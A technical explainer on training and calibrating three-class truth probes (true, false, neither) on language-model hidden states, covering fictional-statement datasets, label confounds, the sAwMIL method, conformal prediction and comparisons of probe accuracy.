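Dies and colleagues use fictional statements to separate strangeness from ignorance. The 700 statements about cities use places from Wikipedia's lists of fictional settlements and city-states. Another 804 use made-up drugs and diseases from online lists and a spoof medical guide, *The Thackery T. Lambshead Pocket Guide to Eccentric & Discredited Diseases*. The last 2,448 use words invented by Roald Dahl and words from two constructed languages, Dothraki (from *Game of Thrones*) and Na'vi (from *Avatar*).

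They also generate a second set of synthetic names, this time from the letter patterns of the fictional ones. This gives a two-by-two design:

| | Real-world spelling patterns | Fictional spelling patterns |
|---|---|---|
| The model has probably read about it | *true* and *false* statements | fictional statements |
| The model has almost certainly not read about it | original synthetic statements | new synthetic statements |

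Spelling probably doesn't explain any difference in how a probe or a model treats the fictional statements and the new synthetic ones. Dies and colleagues ran three checks on whether the design works as intended.

The spelling check ranks each set's letter pairs from most to least common and compares how often the sets use the pair at each rank. Both synthetic sets roughly follow the curve of the statements they imitate. This is fairly weak evidence of similar spelling, because the curve shows how unevenly a set uses its letter pairs but not which pairs they are. English text in a simple substitution cipher would have the same curve as ordinary English. A better reason to expect similar spelling is that the generator is built to copy letter patterns.

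Next, they measured the average distance between the hidden states within each set. The fictional statements were about as close together as the synthetic ones, or closer. If the fictional statements had been widely scattered, that alone might have explained why relabeling them as true generally disturbs other judgments less.

The third check estimates familiarity from the probabilities that the model assigns to the names:

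$$\text{Fam}(s) = \frac{1}{|O(s)|}\sum_{t_i \in O(s)} p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$$

Here $O(s)$ is the set of tokens that belong to the key names or nouns in statement $s$, and $p(t_i \mid t_{<i})$ is the probability of each such token given everything before it. Words that all the statements share, such as "is located in", don't count. The results for Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, are typical:

| | *True* | *False* | Fictional, true in its story | All fictional | Synthetic, real-world spelling | Synthetic, fictional spelling |
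|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City Locations | 0.229 | 0.220 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Medical Indications | 0.365 | 0.355 | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Word Definitions | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The columns are ordered from most to least familiar, on average across all 21 models and three datasets. The gap between fictional and synthetic statements is reliable. The order of the two synthetic sets means little, since they differ by at most 0.001 in all but the two Mistral models.

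Fictional statements also vary a lot in how close their scores are to those of real ones. Fictional cities score close to real ones, and higher in the chat version of Gemma-7B (0.159 against 0.141 for true statements). This may be because some of them are set in real places, such as Quahog, Rhode Island, from the cartoon *Family Guy*. Fictional medicine is far less familiar than real medicine. Since false statements score almost as high as true ones, the measure reflects familiarity with the names much more than knowledge of the fact that connects them.

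Dies and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't fully separate familiarity from everything that goes with it. The checks also don't settle whether a *neither* probe detects strange names or missing support. One way to find out would be to train the probe with only synthetic statements in the *neither* class, then run it on names for which these explanations predict different labels. The Hungarian city of Székesfehérvár, for example, has an unusual name for an English text, but many models will have learned where it is. The probe would tend to label a statement about the city *neither* if it detects strange names, but not if it detects missing support.

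### World labels and model labels

The *true* and *false* labels raise a different problem, since they come from a gazetteer, a drug database and a dictionary, not from the model. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad illustrate this with the statement "The city of Bissau is in Congo". It is false, because Bissau is the capital of Guinea-Bissau. The right label for a particular model depends on what that model has learned:

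| What the model has learned | World label | Model label |
|---|---|---|
| Bissau is in Guinea-Bissau | *false* | *false* |
| Nothing about Bissau | *false* | *neither* |
| Bissau is in Congo | *false* | *true* |

A probe that read the beliefs of all three models perfectly would match the world labels for only one of them. A probe that matched the labels for all three would have to be using something other than the models' beliefs.

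World labels also affect what a probe learns in training. If a model has learned nothing about 200 of the real cities in a dataset, it has no basis for telling true statements about them from false ones, so a binary probe gets conflicting examples. This may do little more than lower the probe's accuracy.

The consequences are worse for a three-class probe. World labels put statements about these 200 cities under *true* or *false* and statements about invented cities under *neither*, but the model has no support for any of them. To fit these labels, the probe has to use some other difference between the two groups, such as how odd the names look, which is a shortcut it should avoid.

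This probably happens to some extent in all three datasets. The statement "PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors" is labeled *true*, but a model with 3 billion parameters, the smallest size tested, may well have learned nothing about PR-104. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticize earlier work for assuming that world labels match model labels, yet their own *true* and *false* labels are world labels, and only their *neither* class is based on what a model could have learned.

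*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* finds patterns that recur across models. It cautions that these patterns may partly come from the statements and the probing method, which are the same for every model.

### Getting closer to model labels

The easiest remedy is to ask the model each question in several wordings, keep only the facts on which its answers agree, and use those answers as labels. Asking about each statement's negation too helps exclude models that answer "false" to everything. The resulting dataset is smaller and consists mostly of easy facts, so the probe will look better than it would on more ordinary material.

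This remedy becomes circular if the probe is meant to test whether a model encodes something different from what it outputs. The labels are then the model's own output, so a probe that matches them perfectly may only predict answers. The filter also discards the facts that the model encodes but can't reliably output, which are the most interesting cases for such a study.

*LUMOS* instead looks at the training data, which is public for the OLMo 2 family of models. The researchers counted exact matches in the data for the names of people, places, concepts and other entities, then generated multiple-choice questions from the passages. They used events after March 25, 2025 for questions that the models could not have seen.

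These counts avoid the circularity because they depend on neither the model's answers nor the probe. But exposure only shows that the model could have learned something. On questions about entities that occur exactly once in the training data, the OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters chose the right answer 53.6%, 60.9% and 68.2% of the time, respectively. Guessing would give 25%. So one model can know something that another with the same exposure does not, and the two then need different labels.

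Exact matching also misses paraphrases and facts that a model can infer. For example, a model trained on many mentions of "Guinea-Bissau" might infer that Bissau isn't in Congo, even if its training data doesn't include that statement. The method requires access to the full training data, which few developers provide.

Questions about later events are attractive as *neither* examples because every name in them can be familiar. However, models can sometimes guess the answers, so *LUMOS* put each question to all three models 11 times in open-ended form and dropped it if any of the 33 answers was right. This filter is again circular, because it keeps only questions the models fail, so their low accuracy on those questions is partly a result of the selection. It also removes many questions that the models only guessed. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of a lucky guess, a question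 has only a $0.95^{33} \approx 0.18$ probability of surviving.

*LUMOS* acknowledges this bias and reports that the gap in accuracy between seen and unseen questions also appears without the filter, though its size varies. Even on the filtered questions, the models picked the right answer from a list 33% to 44% of the time. So it's not safe to assume that a model has no support for any answer about events after its training.

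A researcher can also train a model to hold a known belief, for example that Bissau is in Congo, and label the statement accordingly. However, the new belief may not resemble those the model acquired in the ordinary way. The researcher also has to check that the training worked, and using the model's answers or another probe to do this makes the method circular again.

With an open model like OLMo 2, it seems best to combine the first two remedies. The *true* and *false* statements can come from facts that occur often in the training data and that the model gets right in several wordings, and the *neither* statements from events after the training data ends. Everything in between can go into a separate, unlabeled test set. The researcher can't compute accuracy on this set, but can still check whether the probe's output changes gradually as facts get rarer.

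### Confounds to check

Before training a probe on a new dataset, it is worth checking for at least these confounds:

- **Wording.** Each template should be about equally common in every class. This needs particular attention in Word Definitions, which uses three templates. It also helps to train a simple classifier on the text alone, for example on counts of letter triples, with no access to the language model. If this classifier can pick out the *neither* statements, the probe may be relying on the same cues.
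- **Familiarity.** Report the token probabilities of the names for each class. Then add cases in which familiarity and belief come apart, such as well-known fictional places, obscure real cities, and invented cities in real countries. If the probe's output follows the token probabilities in these cases, it probably measures familiarity.
- **Negation.** Report results separately for affirmative and negated statements, since an average can hide a failure on one of them. The three datasets negate only with "not", so a few other forms are useful too, such as "Riga lies outside Estonia" or "It is false that Riga is in Estonia".
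- **Ambiguous names.** City Locations keeps a name that belongs to cities in several countries and pairs it with each of them. A statement that puts Lima in the United States can therefore be *true*, because there is a Lima in Ohio, even if the model takes it to be about the capital of Peru. The opposite can happen with towns too small for the dataset. There is a Paris in Ontario, so "The city of Paris is located in Canada" is false only if it refers to the famous Paris. In an exploratory analysis, Dies and colleagues looked at true statements that lost their status as beliefs when the labels or the prompt changed. Ambiguous names were a recurring theme in 10 of the 21 models. Some came from Word Definitions, where "Johnson" counts as a lexicographer. The simplest solution is to remove such names or to add a detail that identifies the right one, such as a region or a first name.

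## Fitting a three-class probe and calibrating its scores

Once the statements have labels, a researcher has to decide which hidden states to train the probe on, how to fit it and how far to trust its scores.

### Which layer

Researchers usually train a probe on every layer and use the best one. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did this for 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, on each of their three datasets. For sAwMIL, the three-class probe they designed, the best layer was in the second quarter of the network in 24 of the 48 cases, the third quarter in 22 and the last quarter in 2.

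The best layer also depends on the probe. On the statements about cities, the best layer was on average 57% of the way through the network for sAwMIL and 73% for the mean-difference probe. So it's safer to repeat the search for each new probe than to copy a layer number from another paper.

Reporting the highest test score from 32 layers can slightly overstate how well a probe works, because part of that score is luck. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* avoids this by choosing attention heads using separate validation data. The researchers trained 1,024 preliminary probes, one for each attention head of LLaMA2-7b-chat, and used their validation accuracy to decide which heads should feed the final probe.

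### Which token

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gives the standard argument for probing the last token. These models process text from left to right, so only the last token's hidden state can include information from all the other tokens. This shows that the last hidden state could contain the truth signal, but not that the signal is strongest there.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) looked for the signal at every token of models' answers to questions. The signal was strong right after the question, faded as the answer went on and peaked at the exact answer tokens. It rose again toward the end, but not to the same level. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) defines exact answer tokens as those that carry the critical information, such as "Columbia" in an answer about the capital of South Carolina. If the answer continues with a remark about the river that runs through Columbia,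 the last token is probably a worse place to look than "Columbia".

In a dataset of statements, the actualized part, meaning the words that complete the claim, corresponds to the exact answer. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia." this is "Latvia" and the full stop. The last token of such a short sentence is in the actualized part, so the choice of token matters little. It matters much more in running text, where nobody has marked the end of each claim.

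A probe trained on last tokens can be applied to every token in running text. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tried this with the mean-difference probe on Llama-3-8B. The probe often gave confident scores to tokens before the country name, when there was no claim to judge yet. In one false statement followed by further text, it scored the full stop at 0.39, on the "false" side, and the question mark at the end at 0.95. It also gave confident scores to parts of a sentence that makes no claim.

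This isn't surprising, since the training data contained only last tokens and so didn't constrain the scores on other tokens. Scoring a whole sentence by its highest token score, as is usual, makes the problem worse. If a sentence has nine irrelevant tokens, each with an independent 5% chance of a stray high score, the chance that at least one of them has such a score is $1 - 0.95^9 \approx 37\%$.

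### How sAwMIL learns from whole sentences

sAwMIL stands for Sparse-Aware Multiple-Instance Learning. It treats a statement as a *bag* of hidden states, one for each token at the chosen layer. In multiple-instance learning, the training labels belong to the bags and not to the items in them. *Convex Formulation of Multiple Instance Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Bags* (2017) gives the usual rule, that a bag is positive if at least one item in it is positive and negative if none is.

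For a probe that has to pick out true statements, the positive bags are the true statements, each of which should contain at least one token that signals truth. The negative bags are the *false* and *neither* statements, which should contain no such token. This assumption is reasonable for statements that make a single claim, but it fails for "Riga is in Latvia and Tallinn is in Russia", which is false as a whole even though its first half should signal truth. The problem doesn't arise in the three datasets, which contain only simple statements that relate two things.

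Training has three stages. We follow the statement "The city of Riga is in Latvia." through them, assuming that the model splits it into eight tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop.

#### Stage 1: a classifier for bags

A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible gap. Some points may fall inside the gap or on the wrong side, but each one adds a penalty. In an ordinary SVM, every positive example should score at least +1 and every negative one at most −1.

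Stage 1 applies the usual requirement to every token in a negative bag. In a positive bag it isn't clear which token should score high, so the requirement applies to the bag's average. If one token out of $|B|$ deserves +1 and the rest deserve −1, the average is

$$\frac{1 - (|B| - 1)}{|B|} = \frac{2 - |B|}{|B|}$$

which is −0.75 for the eight tokens about Riga. The full problem is

$$\min_{\theta,\,\beta,\,\xi}\; \frac{\|\theta\|^2}{2} + \frac{C}{N^-}\sum_{h}\xi_h + \frac{C}{N^+}\sum_{B}\xi_B$$

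subject to

$$h\cdot\theta + \beta \le -1 + \xi_h \quad\text{for each token in a negative bag,}$$

$$\bar h_B\cdot\theta + \beta \ge \frac{2-|B|}{|B|} - \xi_B \quad\text{for each positive bag.}$$

Here $\bar h_B$ is the average hidden state in bag $B$, $N^-$ is the number of tokens in the negative bags and $N^+$ is the number of positive bags. Each $\xi$ is zero or more and measures how far a token or bag falls short of its requirement, and $C$ sets the penalty for falling short. The gap is $2/\|\theta\|$ wide, so a smaller $\|\theta\|$ means a wider gap. Unlike the problems that some other SVMs for bags solve, this one is convex, so a solver can't get stuck in an inferior local solution.

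The requirement on the average leads the classifier to "Latvia" because the model processes text from left to right. The six tokens of "The city of Riga is in" therefore have the same hidden states in the false statement "The city of Riga is in Estonia." If both statements are in the training data, the false one requires each of these six tokens to score −1 or lower, so their total is at most −6. The eight tokens of the true statement must average at least −0.75, which means a total of at least −6. So the scores of "Latvia" and the full stop have to add up to at least 0, for example +1 and −1.

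#### Stage 2: new labels for tokens

Stage 2 uses the stage 1 classifier to score every token in every positive bag. It then sets a cutoff at the $1-\eta$ quantile of these scores, so that only the top fraction $\eta$ of tokens reach it. A token gets a positive label if it reaches the cutoff and lies in the actualized part. All other tokens get a negative label.

With made-up scores and a cutoff of 0.2, the result for Riga is:

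| Token | Stage 1 score | Reaches 0.2? | In actualized part? | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | −1.1 | no | no | negative |
| city | −1.2 | no | no | negative |
| of | −1.0 | no | no | negative |
| Riga | 0.3 | yes | no | negative |
| is | −0.9 | no | no | negative |
| in | −0.7 | no | no | negative |
| Latvia | 1.3 | yes | yes | positive |
| . | 0.1 | no | yes | negative |

The average score is −0.4, so the bag meets its requirement of −0.75. "Riga" has a stray high score, but the second condition excludes it.

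That condition is most useful for a probe that picks out *neither* statements. No *true* or *false* statement begins with "The city of Staakess", so nothing in stage 1 directly penalizes a high score on the invented city, and the classifier may rely on it entirely. Stage 2 labels the tokens of "Staakess" as negative, so the final classifier has to rely on the invented country instead. This reduces the risk that the probe only detects odd names, but doesn't remove it, because the country has an odd name too.

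Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's Python package, sAwMIL, sets $\eta$ to 0.1 by default. With eight tokens per statement, that allows at most 0.8 positive tokens per statement on average, so some true statements end up with none. These may well be facts that the model never learned. If so, the new labels are closer to the model labels than the original ones were, because statements the model has no support for no longer count as examples of truth. But stage 1 may also have missed facts that the model did learn.

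Stage 2 never makes this correction in negative bags. If a model believes that Bissau is in Congo, all the tokens in that statement still count as negative examples for the truth probe. Statements about obscure real cities also remain negative examples for the *neither* probe, even if the model knows nothing about those cities. So sAwMIL doesn't solve the problem that world labels cause for the third class.

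Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) set $\eta$ to 0.95 in a code example in *sAwMIL* where every item in a bag is relevant. When $\eta = 1$, the cutoff is the lowest score, so every token in the actualized part gets a positive label and stage 1 no longer affects the result. Comparing a small $\eta$ with $\eta = 1$ would therefore be an easy way to measure how much stage 1 contributes beyond the information about where the claim ends.

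#### Stage 3: an ordinary classifier

The last stage ignores the bags and fits an ordinary SVM to all the tokens with their new labels. In this example, "Latvia" is a positive example and the other seven tokens are negative ones, as is every token from the *false* and *neither* statements. The objective is

$$\min_{\theta,\,\beta,\,\xi}\; \frac{\|\theta\|^2}{2} + \frac{C}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\xi_i$$

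where $N$ is the number of tokens and each token has its own requirement. The resulting $\theta$ and $\beta$ are the finished probe.

The two classes are now very unequal. About 38% of the statements about cities are *true*, so with $\eta = 0.1$ fewer than 4% of all tokens are positive. Stage 1 gives the two sides equal weight by averaging their penalties separately, but stage 3 doesn't, so it is worth checking that the finished probe still gives high scores to a reasonable share of the positive tokens.

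To score a new sentence, the package takes the highest score among its tokens and counts the sentence as positive if that score is at least 0. The researcher has to know where the actualized part is in the training statements, but not in new sentences. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad criticize earlier probes for assuming in advance where the signal is, yet their own training relies on similar knowledge. Datasets made from templates already include this information, but someone would have to annotate ordinary text.

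On the example sentences used for the mean-difference probe, sAwMIL responded only to tokens in the actualized part, and not at all to the sentence without a claim. These are a few selected examples, but they suggest that training on all the tokens fixes the stray scores.

The three stages follow an algorithm that Razvan Bunescu and Raymond Mooney published in 2007, and only the relabeling rule in stage 2 is new.

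### Joining three probes

The procedure so far gives one *one-vs-all probe*, which separates a single class from all the others. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train three of them, called is-true, is-false and is-neither. The statement about Riga is a positive bag for is-true and a negative bag for the other two. Each probe has its own direction, so the direction for falsehood need not be the opposite of the one for truth.

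The three probes come from separate training runs, so their scores have no common unit and need rescaling before a comparison makes sense. A softmax then turns the scaled scores $z_k$ into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the scaled scores for Riga are 0.8 for *true*, −1.8 for *false* and −0.4 for *neither*. Their exponentials are 2.226, 0.165 and 0.670, which add up to 3.061. Dividing each by this total gives about 0.73 for *true*, 0.05 for *false* and 0.22 for *neither*.

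The softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. Each class gets a probability of one third whether all three scores are 3, so that every class seems to fit, or all three are −3, so that none does. The first pattern might come from a statement with strong support on both sides, and the second from a sentence that makes no claim, like the one that sAwMIL didn't respond to. The softmax outputs are the same in both cases, so it's a good idea to store the three original scores with them.

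### From scores to prediction sets

Training doesn't ensure that about 73% of the statements with an output of 0.73, such as the one about Riga, are true. *Conformal prediction* leaves these outputs unchanged and uses statements held back from training to decide which labels to rule out. The labels that remain form the *prediction set*.

A simple version keeps every label whose softmax output reaches a cutoff. For Riga, the set is {*true*, *neither*} at a cutoff of 0.20 and {*true*} at 0.25. Conformal prediction calibrates the cutoff on data so that the sets contain the correct label at a known rate.

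Suppose there are 19 calibration statements. For each, record the output that the probe gave to the correct label, and suppose the five lowest values are 0.08, 0.20, 0.31, 0.46 and 0.58. Now take a new statement and a candidate label $y$ with output $p_y$, and calculate

$$\psi_y = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration values} \le p_y}{1 + 19}$$

The label stays in the set if $\psi_y$ is greater than the chosen error rate $\alpha$, here 0.1. The outputs for Riga give:

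- *False* has an output of 0.05. No calibration value is that low, so $\psi$ is 1/20 = 0.05 and the label drops out.
- *Neither* has an output of 0.22. Two values are at or below it, so $\psi$ is 3/20 = 0.15 and the label stays.
- *True* has an output of 0.73. At least five values are below it, so $\psi$ is at least 6/20 = 0.30 and the label stays.

A label is included in the set only if at least two calibration values are at or below its output, so the cutoff is the second-lowest value, 0.20. If that value had been 0.25, the set would have been {*true*}.

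If the new statement comes from the same source as the calibration statements, the output for its correct label is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 values. The correct label drops out only if its output has one of the two lowest ranks, so the error rate is 2/20, or 10%. A bad probe has the same guarantee but produces larger sets. With only eight calibration statements, $\psi$ can't go below 1/9, so no label ever drops out at $\alpha = 0.1$.

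Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use $\alpha = 0.1$ too, but instead of the plain output they use its lead over the strongest rival. They convert this lead into a *nonconformity score*, which is higher if the label fits less well:

$$s_y = \frac{1 - \left(p_y - \max_{k \ne y} p_k\right)}{2}$$

For Riga, this is 0.245 for *true*, 0.755 for *neither* and 0.84 for *false*. The rest of the method is the same, except that $\psi_y$ now counts the calibration statements whose nonconformity score is at least as high as $s_y$. The two methods can disagree. Suppose another statement has outputs of 0.39 for *true*, 0.39 for *false* and 0.22 for *neither*. A plain cutoff gives the same result for *neither* as it did for Riga, because the output is 0.22 in both cases. But the nonconformity score for *neither* is now only 0.585, because no other label has a much higher output, so *neither* is more likely to stay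 in the set.

### Reading the sets

A set with one label is a classification. The set {*true*, *neither*} rules out *false*, but leaves open whether the model believes the statement or has no basis for judging it. The set {*true*, *false*} indicates that the model has a belief about the statement, but not which one. An assistant that looks up every claim not labeled *true* can act on {*false*, *neither*} without knowing which of the two labels is correct.

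An empty set means that every label fits the new statement worse than the correct label fitted most of the calibration statements. With the nonconformity score that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad use, this happens only when the top two labels are close. It doesn't show that the statement is unfamiliar, although they suggest that conformal prediction helps to recognize statements from a different source. An unfamiliar statement with a high softmax output for one label still gets a single-label set.

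A given probe can't produce both empty sets and sets with several labels, apart from exact ties. The label with the highest output always has a nonconformity score of 0.5 or less, and every other label has a score of 0.5 or more. The set therefore contains at most one label if the cutoff is below 0.5, and at least one if it is above 0.5. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the cutoff is below 0.5 for probes that classify more than about 90% of the calibration statements correctly, so these probes abstain by returning an empty set, while less accurate ones abstain by returning several labels.

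This can make accurate probes abstain too often. Suppose a probe's top label is right for 98% of statements. With a large calibration set and $\alpha = 0.1$, about 10% of the sets will lack the correct label. At most 2% can be wrong classifications, so the other 8% or so must be empty. Most of these abstentions are unnecessary, and setting $\alpha$ to about 0.02 would remove most of them. For a weaker probe, the same change would increase abstentions, because more sets would contain several labels. Checking the probe's accuracy first therefore helps in choosing $\alpha$.

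### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is an average over all statements and may not hold for each class. About 24% of the statements about cities are *neither*. If the sets contained the correct label for 97% of *true* and *false* statements but only 68% of *neither* statements, the overall rate would still be 90%. To get a separate guarantee for each class, a researcher can compare each candidate label only with the calibration statements that have that label. This requires enough calibration statements in every class.

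The guarantee also applies to all sets together, not to the single-label sets alone. Suppose 20 of 100 sets contain two labels, one of them correct, and the other 80 contain one label each, which is wrong in 10 of them. The correct label is then in 90 of the 100 sets, but the probe's definite classifications are right in only 70 of 80 cases, or 87.5%.

The guarantee also requires the calibration statements and the new ones to be *exchangeable*, which roughly means that shuffling them together would make no difference. If a probe is calibrated on statements about cities, the guarantee doesn't cover statements about drugs. Calibrating on invented cities also doesn't cover real towns absent from the model's training data, even though statements about both may deserve the label *neither*.

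The guarantee applies only to the kind of labels in the calibration data, which is its most important limit for a study of beliefs. For *true* and *false* statements, these are world labels. If a model believes that Bissau is in Congo and the probe reads this correctly, conformal prediction treats the reading as a bad error. Many such misconceptions would loosen the cutoff, and the sets would include labels that don't match any belief of the model. So a 90% guarantee doesn't mean there is a 90% probability that the model has the belief in question. A guarantee about beliefs would require calibration statements with reliable model labels, which are hard to get.

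### *Neither* by abstention

Conformal prediction also offers a way to get a third label from a probe with only two classes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad calibrate a binary probe on *true* and *false* statements, then use the label *neither* whenever the prediction set doesn't contain exactly one label. For these probes the nonconformity score is

$$s_y = e^{-y \cdot d}$$

where $d$ is the probe's score, a signed distance from the boundary, and $y$ is +1 for the label *true* and −1 for *false*. At $d = 2$, for example, *true* has a nonconformity score of 0.14 and *false* one of 7.39.

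The further a statement is from the boundary, the better its favored label fits by this measure, so the probe can abstain only in a band around the boundary. The method is a version of the stricter threshold that Azaria and Mitchell proposed, with calibration data setting the width of the band. It can't help with *neither* statements far from the boundary, which is where the mean-difference probe on Llama-3-8B put most of the statements about invented cities.

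Abstention is also ambiguous, because a score near the boundary may reflect the model's lack of support or just a weakness of the probe. A trained third class separates these two cases. A high score from the is-neither probe is evidence that the statement resembles the *neither* examples, whereas a prediction set that is empty or has several labels means that the probe couldn't assign a single label.

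Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad leave such undecided statements out of the MCC when scoring sAwMIL with conformal prediction, but count them as *neither* for the binary probes. This makes the comparison somewhat uneven, because sAwMIL can skip hard statements while the binary probes have to label every one.

Training a *neither* class requires examples, and the is-neither probe may learn a shortcut from them, such as the oddness of invented names. Abstention uses no *neither* examples in training or calibration, so it can't learn this shortcut. It is therefore a useful check on the is-neither probe for real but obscure cities, even though it misses many invented ones.

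### Simpler probes and what they assume

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compare sAwMIL with four simpler probes. All of them train on a single hidden state per statement, at the last token.

| Probe | What it fits | Main assumption | Source of the *neither* label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Two averages and a covariance matrix | *True* and *false* differ in their average and spread out in the same way | Abstention |
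| TTPD | One least-squares fit and two logistic regressions | Truth and negation account for the relevant differences | Abstention |
| Supervised PCA | A few main directions of variation and one logistic regression | Truth is among the directions with the most variation | Abstention |
| Multiclass SVM | Three SVMs and a softmax | The last token has the signal for all three classes | Trained class |
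| sAwMIL | Three probes with two SVMs each, and a softmax | At least one token in the actualized part has the signal | Trained class |

The mean-difference probe takes the least computation in principle, but the version in this comparison also multiplies the difference of averages by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how the hidden states vary within each class. This reduces the influence of directions with a lot of irrelevant variation. A hidden state of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, more than the about 3,000 *true* and *false* training statements about cities, so the matrix has no ordinary inverse. The code needs a substitute, such as a pseudoinverse, and the results may depend on which one it uses.

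TTPD, the probe by Bürger and colleagues that uses one direction for truth and one for negation, needs an extra label marking whether each statement contains a "not". It also needs equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. The three datasets are close to balanced in this way, but most ordinary text isn't.

Supervised PCA (principal component analysis) makes little use of the labels until the logistic regression at the end. It first finds the directions that maximize the sum of the variation within classes and the variation between them. That sum is almost the same as the total variation, which doesn't depend on the labels. If truth accounts for little of the variation in the hidden states, this first step may discard it.

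The multiclass SVM is the most informative comparison with sAwMIL because both use three one-vs-all probes and the same softmax. The main difference is that the SVM trains only on last tokens. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did not add conformal prediction to the SVM, but doing so would take very little work because it requires only the probe's outputs on the calibration statements.

sAwMIL costs far more to train than any of these. At about ten tokens each, the training statements about cities make roughly 40,000 hidden states per layer instead of 4,000. A solver that compares every pair of training examples then has to handle 1.6 billion pairs instead of 16 million. sAwMIL also fits two SVMs for each of its three probes, so a search over the 32 layers of Llama-3-8B takes 192 fits, compared with 96 for the multiclass SVM. The package passes these problems to one of three general-purpose solvers,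 sAwMIL's documentation notes, and the default, Gurobi, is a commercial product.

For short statements that end at a known place, the multiclass SVM seems a sensible starting point. It has a trained third class, and the fits are small enough to repeat for many layers, datasets and random splits. sAwMIL is worth the extra computation if the probe has to work on text in which nobody has marked the claims. An option that needs less computation for such text would be to train the multiclass SVM on all tokens, with the class labels for the actualized part and a fourth label, "no claim yet", for everything before it. Comparing this with sAwMIL would also show how much of sAwMIL's advantage comes from its bags and how much from training on the other tokens.

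## How well the probes classify, and what their directions show

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared the probes on 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Seven are base models and nine are tuned for chat, including two with extra training on biomedical text. All 16 date from 2024 and are small by current standards, so the results may not carry over to larger or newer models.

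### Scores within one domain

The table gives each probe's MCC on test statements from the dataset it was trained on, averaged over the 16 models, using each model's best layer. In the last-token rows, the probe uses only the final hidden state of the statement. In the whole-sentence rows, it scores every token and keeps the highest score.

| Probe | Tokens | Cities | Drugs | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
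| Mean difference with abstention | Last | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Supervised PCA with abstention | Last | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Multiclass SVM | Last | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| sAwMIL, decided statements only | Last | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Mean difference with abstention | Whole sentence | below 0.1 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 |
| Multiclass SVM | Whole sentence | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| sAwMIL, decided statements only | Whole sentence | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

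(Direct prompting, a rival method, averaged 0.44 on cities.)

A score of 0.68 on cities is only slightly better than a binary probe could get without abstaining. Suppose a probe separates true from false statements perfectly, never outputs *neither* and splits the invented statements evenly between its two labels. With the class sizes in these datasets, it would score 0.66 on cities, 0.77 on drugs and 0.51 on words. The binary probes in the table barely exceed this on cities and fall short of it on the other two. So by abstaining, they probably lose about as many correct *true* and *false* labels as they gain in correct *neither* labels.

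A binary probe can sometimes abstain on the third class without any training on it. TTPD with abstention averages only 0.67 on cities, but it reaches 0.95 on Llama3-Med42-8B, one of the two biomedical models. That score is possible only if the probe abstains on most of the invented cities. On words, it scores 0.44 for the same model.

The multiclass SVM also uses only the last token, so its lead over the binary probes does not come from token selection. It scores at least 0.25 higher than they do on cities and almost 0.5 higher on words, where *neither* is the largest class. Most of this lead probably comes from training on *neither* examples, though the SVM also fits its directions differently from the binary probes. To isolate the effect of the third class, a researcher could train an SVM on *true* and *false* statements alone, add abstention and compare it with the multiclass version.

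On statements about drugs, the SVM scores no better for the biomedical models (0.81 and 0.83) than for the ordinary chat version of Llama-3.1-8B (0.83). If missing medical knowledge were the main limit on these scores, the biomedical models should do better. Noisy labels could also limit the scores, and extra training wouldn't fix those.

### Two confusion matrices with the same score

The MCC does not show which classes a probe confuses. Take 1,000 statements in roughly the proportions of the cities dataset and two probes with made-up results:

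| | First probe: true | First probe: false | First probe: neither | Second probe: true | Second probe: false | Second probe: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 380 *true* | 342 | 8 | 30 | 272 | 108 | 0 |
| 380 *false* | 8 | 342 | 30 | 108 | 272 | 0 |
| 240 *neither* | 75 | 65 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 240 |

Both probes get 784 statements right and have an MCC of 0.67. The first one is good at telling true from false but gives most *neither* statements a definite label. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found this pattern in the binary probes. (Direct prompting fails in another way, by overusing a single label. For example, the chat version of Qwen-2.5-14B says "false" too often.)

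The second probe recognizes every invented statement but is wrong on 28% of the others. Someone looking for false beliefs in a model would much prefer the first probe. The second could get most of its score from detecting invented names, so a three-class MCC of 0.67 is weak evidence that a probe detects truth at all. It's therefore important to report true-false accuracy separately from detection of *neither* statements.

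### What token selection adds

When sAwMIL has to label every statement, as the SVM always does, the SVM scores slightly higher at the last token on all three datasets. The SVM averages 0.97 on cities, 0.82 on drugs and 0.89 on words, against 0.96, 0.79 and 0.87 for sAwMIL. The table shows sAwMIL slightly ahead on cities and drugs and equal on words because its scores there leave out the statements on which it abstains.

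Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad count sAwMIL as the better probe in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, but their detailed results at the last token are less one-sided. On the dataset about words, the SVM leads for nine of the 16 models, including all seven base models, even though only sAwMIL can skip statements. So there's no sign that sAwMIL's extra training stages help when the end of the claim is known.

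Skipping statements also hides differences between models. With the SVM, Llama-3.2-3B scores 0.78 on drugs and Qwen-2.5-14B scores 0.85, as one would expect if the larger model has learned more. With sAwMIL on decided statements, the same models score 0.85 and 0.87. If a model knows less, a probe that abstains may skip more of the statements that would show this.

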